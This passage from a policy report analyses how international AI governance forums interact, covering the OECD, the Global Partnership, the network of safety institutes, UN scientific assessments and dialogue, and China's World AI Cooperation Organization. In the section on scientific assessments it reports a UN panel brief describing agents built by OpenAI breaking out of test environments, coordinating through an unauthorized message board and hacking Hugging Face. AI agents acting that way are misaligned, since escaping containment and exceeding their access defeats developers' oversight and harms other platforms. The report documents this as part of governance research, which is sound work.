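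Roberts and colleagues reach a similar position but are more critical of the existing forums, which they call a weak regime complex. A few bodies are linked, as when the Hiroshima Process drew on work by the OECD and the Global Partnership, but most work separately. This does little harm where their subjects have little in common, such as autonomous weapons and technical standards for businesses, but more where several bodies write their own general principles or companies can choose among four standards organizations working on AI.

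They reject an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. They also caution that new specialized bodies might divide authority further, and prefer to strengthen existing institutions by aligning targets, sharing information, forming partnerships and creating ways to resolve conflicts. Decentralized institutions need a common body of expertise, which the OECD could provide for now. Ideally, it would have a mandate from the G20, because many countries see the OECD as a European-dominated club. The G20 has similarly delegated parts of international tax policy to the OECD.

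Most of these proposals amount to joint management in the enabling mode, which spread information among environmental treaties but led to hardly any significant decisions. Better links will help if AI forums fail to cooperate mainly because they know too little about each other. But neither better links nor a central organization will achieve much if the cause is that the United States and China regard AI as a source of power over each other. Cihon and colleagues had also raised the possibility that the real problem is geopolitical rather than structural.

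*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts the regime complex as a reasonable description of how governments and companies deal with commercial AI. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, it argues that strategic rivalry causes fragmentation and that no institutional design can repair it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the arguments of both Klein and Patrick and Roberts and colleagues, and still recommends a conditional treaty on AI safety. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favor decentralization, arguing that only networks of institutions can keep pace with AI development.

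These writers disagree less than they appear to, because they often have different parts of AI policy in mind. Separate forums can coexist tolerably well on consumer protection or technical terminology, where a poor rule can be corrected later. But preventing a catastrophe may require every leading developer to accept the same limit, in which case a forum that one major power ignores is of little use.

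### Mapping the field

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) propose separating the task of explaining how AI governance works from the task of assessing whether it is good.

At the start of 2021, the OECD was already central to the main AI governance initiatives. Most governments and organizations had taken up AI within existing bodies, and the Global Partnership was one of very few new bodies founded by states. The G20 had used the OECD's principles, the Global Partnership had its secretariat at the OECD, and the OECD ran a large public database of national AI policies. It could not make binding rules, so its influence depended on its expertise and on others' willingness to use its texts. The later history of the definition is consistent with this central role, but the Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley summit and China's initiative have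 since given governments other places to turn to.

Later studies counted more institutions. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith proposed four dimensions for describing such a field, which are roughly how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ (diversity), how closely they overlap (density) and whether some rank above others (hierarchy). Geith also assembled data on international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024, then coded more than a hundred institutions in a 2025 study with Lundgren and Tallberg. Guey, Bougault and colleagues, in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), summarize that study as finding a field without hierarchy, concentrated in Europe and only weakly differentiated by function.

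The last finding matters for the debate over centralization because Klein and Patrick's case depends on different institutions doing different jobs. If a hundred institutions mostly do similar things, that division of labour has yet to develop, and the result is closer to the duplication Klein and Patrick warned of.

Guey and colleagues coded far fewer cases, fifteen, but also asked what each one stands for. They chose prominent instruments from four blocs: Western and like-minded bodies, universal organizations, regional strategies of developing countries, and a group led by China. From public documents they recorded who may join, how much formal machinery exists (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership) and how strongly each text emphasizes certain principles. Each principle received 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of them make up an index:

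orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2 to +3. A separate scale for breadth of membership runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state. Another scale, from 0 to 2, measures how much a body emphasizes closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The table gives eleven of the fifteen results. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies, including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

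| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Emphasis on the development gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| OECD Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
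| UNESCO Recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| China's proposed organization | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that China's proposed organization would fill a gap. It would be open to all states, require no shared political values and put development first, a combination so far found only in China's own 2023 initiative. They see a second pole forming in AI governance, opposite the Western bodies.

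The formula builds part of this opposition into the result. Because it subtracts safety from development, a text that fully emphasizes both gets the same contribution from the pair as a text that mentions neither. The zero point is also misleading. With three principles on one side and two on the other, a text that gives full weight to all five scores +1.0. UNESCO has this score, so readers cannot tell from the index alone whether it leans towards development or emphasizes all five principles equally.

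Selecting instruments to represent four blocs has a similar effect, because it makes finding blocs likely. The researchers acknowledge that they imposed the two axes on the data and that others might score the texts differently, and they did not formally test whether independent coders would agree. The separate development scale is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the subtraction. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments gets the top score on it, while six of the other seven do. This supports the claim that Western bodies have neglected poorer countries' concerns, but it does not show that attention to safety was the reason.

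### What a map leaves out

All these studies draw on the same research tradition as the environmental work, but they use only part of it. Cihon and colleagues, Roberts and colleagues, and Guey and colleagues write about a regime complex but do not use the concept of interplay or interplay management. Klein and Patrick's paper has the regime complex in its title. The Institute for Law & AI likewise describes Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* as a history of the "global AI regime complex" and a guide to building new institutions. Cihon and colleagues come closest to the concepts of interplay and interplay management. Their definition of a regime complex, from an article that Oran Young co-wrote, includes potentially problematic interactions, and the monitoring of conflict and coordination they propose would record something very like disruption and interplay management.

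To establish interplay, a researcher has to name a source and a target, trace the path between them, and give some reason to think that the target would otherwise have developed differently. The map by Guey and colleagues puts the OECD Principles, the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act in three different positions, but does not show that all three use nearly the same definition of AI, or which took it from which.

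Closeness on a map is equally hard to interpret. Two institutions may resemble each other because one copied the other, because the same governments wrote both their texts, or because both copied a third institution. Researchers at George Mason University look for emulation among AI policies and find that Spain's thinking on AI has much in common with that of Latin American governments. Spain and these governments may have influenced each other, but the OECD Principles shaped policy in both the EU and Latin America, which would produce the same resemblance without any contact between Spain and Latin America.

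A count of overlaps also cannot establish whether they do any harm. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that the effects depend on why governments and other actors turn an overlap into an open conflict over whose norms should prevail. These actors may use two AI forums that share only one topic to pursue a larger dispute, even if they never clash over two forums with nearly identical mandates. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from the negotiations, such as the drafts, the delegates' instructions and the reasons they gave for choosing one forum over another.

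## Attempts to coordinate the AI forums: 2024 to December 2026

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed 39 experts to a High-level Advisory Body on AI to advise on international AI governance. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), compared seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. Every country in the UN's Western group took part in at least one, but 118 countries took part in none, including 48 of the 54 in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group.

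The figure of seven means little because the sample includes a G7 statement, so only the seven G7 members could have qualified. The figure of 118 is more informative, although the sample leaves out regional strategies and the UNESCO Recommendation, which nearly every state adopted.

The advisory body also described a coordination gap. No global mechanism connected the organizations that write technical standards for AI, the groups that assess the science, and the programmes that help poorer countries build expertise. The UN had the same problem internally. The report lists 29 non-binding documents about AI from the UN and related organizations, developed in separate fields without a common strategy. UNESCO deals mainly with ministries of education and science, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with telecommunications ministries, and the International Labour Organization with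 labour ministries. A similar split between ministries had helped produce contradictory rules on genetic resources.

The experts' proposals included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat as "glue". UN members promised a panel and an annual dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and settled the terms in August 2025. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the experts' recommendations with inspiring the Compact. But the experts' final report came out only days before governments adopted the Compact, so any influence must have come mostly through their interim report of December 2023 and contacts during the negotiations.

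Nobody designed these efforts or the others since 2024 with the 2009 framework in mind, so the levels and modes of management given below are this report's own classification.

### The Global Partnership and the Hiroshima code

The OECD hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. According to an OECD (2024) concept note, the members spent that year negotiating a replacement. The result was a merger, which the OECD (2024) announced at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024. The new partnership kept the Global Partnership's name and combined its members with those of the OECD, for a total of 44 countries. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, ministers set the partnership's direction in a council that also includes senior people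 from business and civil society. OECD staff support the work.

This was joint management in the regulatory mode, since the two bodies agreed on common rules for membership, decisions and budgets. The joint bodies of environmental treaties rarely achieved anything so substantial. Agreement was probably easier here because the two bodies already shared a set of principles and a secretariat, so they had little to reconcile.

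The merger's effect on other institutions is less clear. At a meeting in 2026, ministers praised the partnership for connecting research with policy and bringing technical issues to policymakers' attention, according to the OECD (2026). This is the members' own assessment, and bringing issues to policymakers' attention does not necessarily change their decisions. The merger also did little for the 118 absent countries. New members of the partnership must be committed to the OECD Recommendation, and Senegal is the only African country on the OECD's list of the partnership's members.

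The OECD also began collecting reports for the G7, whose Hiroshima Process had produced a code of conduct for AI companies but no regular way to find out whether and how companies followed it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework, in which companies answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and label AI-generated content. About twenty organizations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them.

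This is joint management in the enabling mode. One institution asked another that was better equipped for the task to do it, as the convention on endangered species did with the World Customs Organization. The framework has made companies' practices easier to compare. It would change other bodies' decisions if, for example, governments accepted these answers in place of their own reporting requirements. That would also spare companies some duplicate reporting.

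### The network of safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, at the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name describes technical work that governments can cooperate on even if they disagree about how much to regulate AI.

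Its main published output is a series of joint tests. In one exercise, members tested the same models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. In another, in 2025, they tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. The tests were meant to improve the methods as much as to judge the models, because two institutes can get different results for the same model just because they translate a question or configure the software differently.

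The network fits the framework imperfectly because the institutes are national agencies, not international institutions. Its work is closest to joint management in the enabling mode. The members learn from each other, but none has to accept another's results or act on them. China signed the Bletchley declaration but was not among the network's founders. Kerry and colleagues had expected this pattern, in which like-minded allies cooperate most deeply and wider groups are limited by having less in common.

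### Two scientific assessments

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UN has since produced its own assessment. The 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took three months to write a first report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026). The panel presented the report in Geneva in July 2026.

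The panel has a broader remit than the *Safety Report*, which concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, but the two overlap in practice. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on a central subject of the *Safety Report*, the risk that AI agents will act against their developers' intentions. As the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts, the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

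Some duplication may be useful, because two independent groups can catch each other's mistakes, and governments that would distrust a report begun by Britain may accept one from a panel that the whole UN created. But each side in a negotiation may also cite the assessment it prefers. Before the panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that there had been surprisingly little public discussion of how such efforts should work together, and that AI's effects were harder to measure than those of climate change and more entangled in geopolitics. The UN's advisory body wanted the panel to work with research efforts led by other institutions. The advisory panels of the ozone and climate regimes went further and wrote joint assessments, whereas the two AI groups have published separately.

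The UN panel belongs to the overarching level and the enabling mode because the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, created it to inform governments whatever other forums they use. The one possible case of influence is the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, held on 23 September 2026, shortly after the brief appeared. If delegates relied on the brief, this was cognitive interaction. But the timing alone cannot establish that they did, and France, which convened the meeting, argued for it on the separate ground that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

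### The Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The Dialogue is open to all governments and also includes companies, researchers and campaign groups. It is meant for discussing cooperation and sharing experience, so it too is overarching management in the enabling mode. It does not replace the G7, G20 or OECD and has no authority over them. *Dialogue as Governance* describes it as a place where governments can compare these forums' approaches, argue about them and sometimes make them compatible.

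The speeches in Geneva differed on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Neither did Japan's, which suggests that the division is not simply between the G7 and everyone else. Wider access to AI technology had broader support, and the chairs of the meeting also noted common concern about protecting children, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

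The chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, acknowledging that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". So far the Dialogue has produced contacts and a record of positions. The next meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their task is harder, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first real test of the Dialogue's influence will be whether the OECD, the G7 or any other forum later adopts something from the agreed text.

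### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they said should remain the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). More countries followed on 31 July, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

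By November 2026, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members. China's legislature approved ratification of the founding agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and described the organization as still being set up (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force.

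According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has examined the text, any state may apply to join. The organization will deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, providing training, encouraging open-source software, and aligning national rules and technical standards. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend, so with 38 members, 26 could meet and 18 could carry a disputed vote. Magliveras points out that the low threshold for entry into force allows an early start but could leave the organization with very few members.

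Experts disagree about whether China's World AI Cooperation Organization is a case of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states found a new institution to contest the rules of an existing one. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 describes it as a parallel institution built to normalize state control of information. On this view, it doesn't need to replace other forums, because its members can carry China's approach into them. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks the organization looks more like a framework for help that China already gives to individual countries, and that treating it mainly as a rule-making body may be the wrong starting point.

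The agreement gives the organization a mandate to align rules and standards, which could put it in competition with the OECD. But it also directs the organization to promote convergence with the UN process and to cooperate with other international bodies, which amounts to unilateral management in the regulatory mode. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

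Brazil and Serbia belong to both the World AI Cooperation Organization and the Global Partnership, so the membership does not divide neatly into two camps. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that they are among the new organization's founders, and as members of the Global Partnership they commit themselves to the OECD Recommendation. If the two institutions issued conflicting standards, these countries would have a reason to object in both.

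For now, the organization includes states that the Western forums mostly left out, and it is too early to call it competitive. The term would fit if its council adopted standards that contradict the OECD's, or if its members began voting as a bloc at the UN for texts prepared in Shanghai.

### What rivalry rules out

The United States has opposed a larger UN role more openly than any other major power. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. At the Security Council's meeting in September 2026, Kratsios said that discussions of AI among governments must not "drift toward global governance",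 according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The United States still takes part in talks. At the Geneva Dialogue it argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, according to TNW.

These positions support a serious objection to coordinating the forums at all. Joint management works best where institutions have compatible aims. If the United States wants no global rules and China wants a prominent role in writing them, exchanging documents or bringing the two into the same meeting will not reconcile them, because each already understands the other's position. Even Kerry and colleagues, who favour a network of forums, expect little deep cooperation between the two countries in bodies such as the UN. They argue that no broad consensus on military AI is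 possible until the two agree.

The trade and environmental bodies developed a division of labour despite their different aims, but most states belonged to both and so had reason to avoid contradictory obligations. That pressure is much weaker among the AI forums, because the United States belongs to the OECD but China does not, and China leads an organization that the United States has not joined. The pressure falls mainly on countries with ties to both sides, such as Brazil.

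Still, the United States and China have agreed on some things. In 2024 each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution was on safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was on helping countries build capacity. By October 2026 they had also made what the NYU Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. They made it directly with each other, so in the framework's terms it was autonomous management. Unofficial meetings of experts may have helped prepare for official talks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits such meetings, including one in Beijing in 2024, with joint statements on preventing misuse and loss of control that informed later negotiations, though it is hard to know how much difference the statements made.

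The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) draws a strategy from 714 policy documents of the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. It recommends that governments cooperate in specific domains, where practical successes can build on each other, without first agreeing on broad principles. The documents are better evidence of what these institutions want than of what rivals will accept, since China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO. But the strategy fits events since 2024, as the United States and China agreed on incidents while disagreeing about global governance.

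The objection therefore holds for some tasks but not others. A government that learns of a dangerous failure in a rival's AI system can protect itself, even if the two agree on nothing else. A limit on how powerful AI systems may become would require political agreement, because complying would burden each side and benefit it only if the other complied too. Better links between forums can help governments exchange warnings, but they cannot supply that agreement.

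A division of tasks would not necessarily be neutral either. If China's organization trained officials in developing countries while the network of institutes worked on testing methods, their tasks would hardly overlap. But Blablová suggests in the CEIAS collection that norms may spread more through infrastructure and AI models than through documents. Countries that received both their training and their models from China might therefore also adopt its approach to safety, without any forum having decided that they should.
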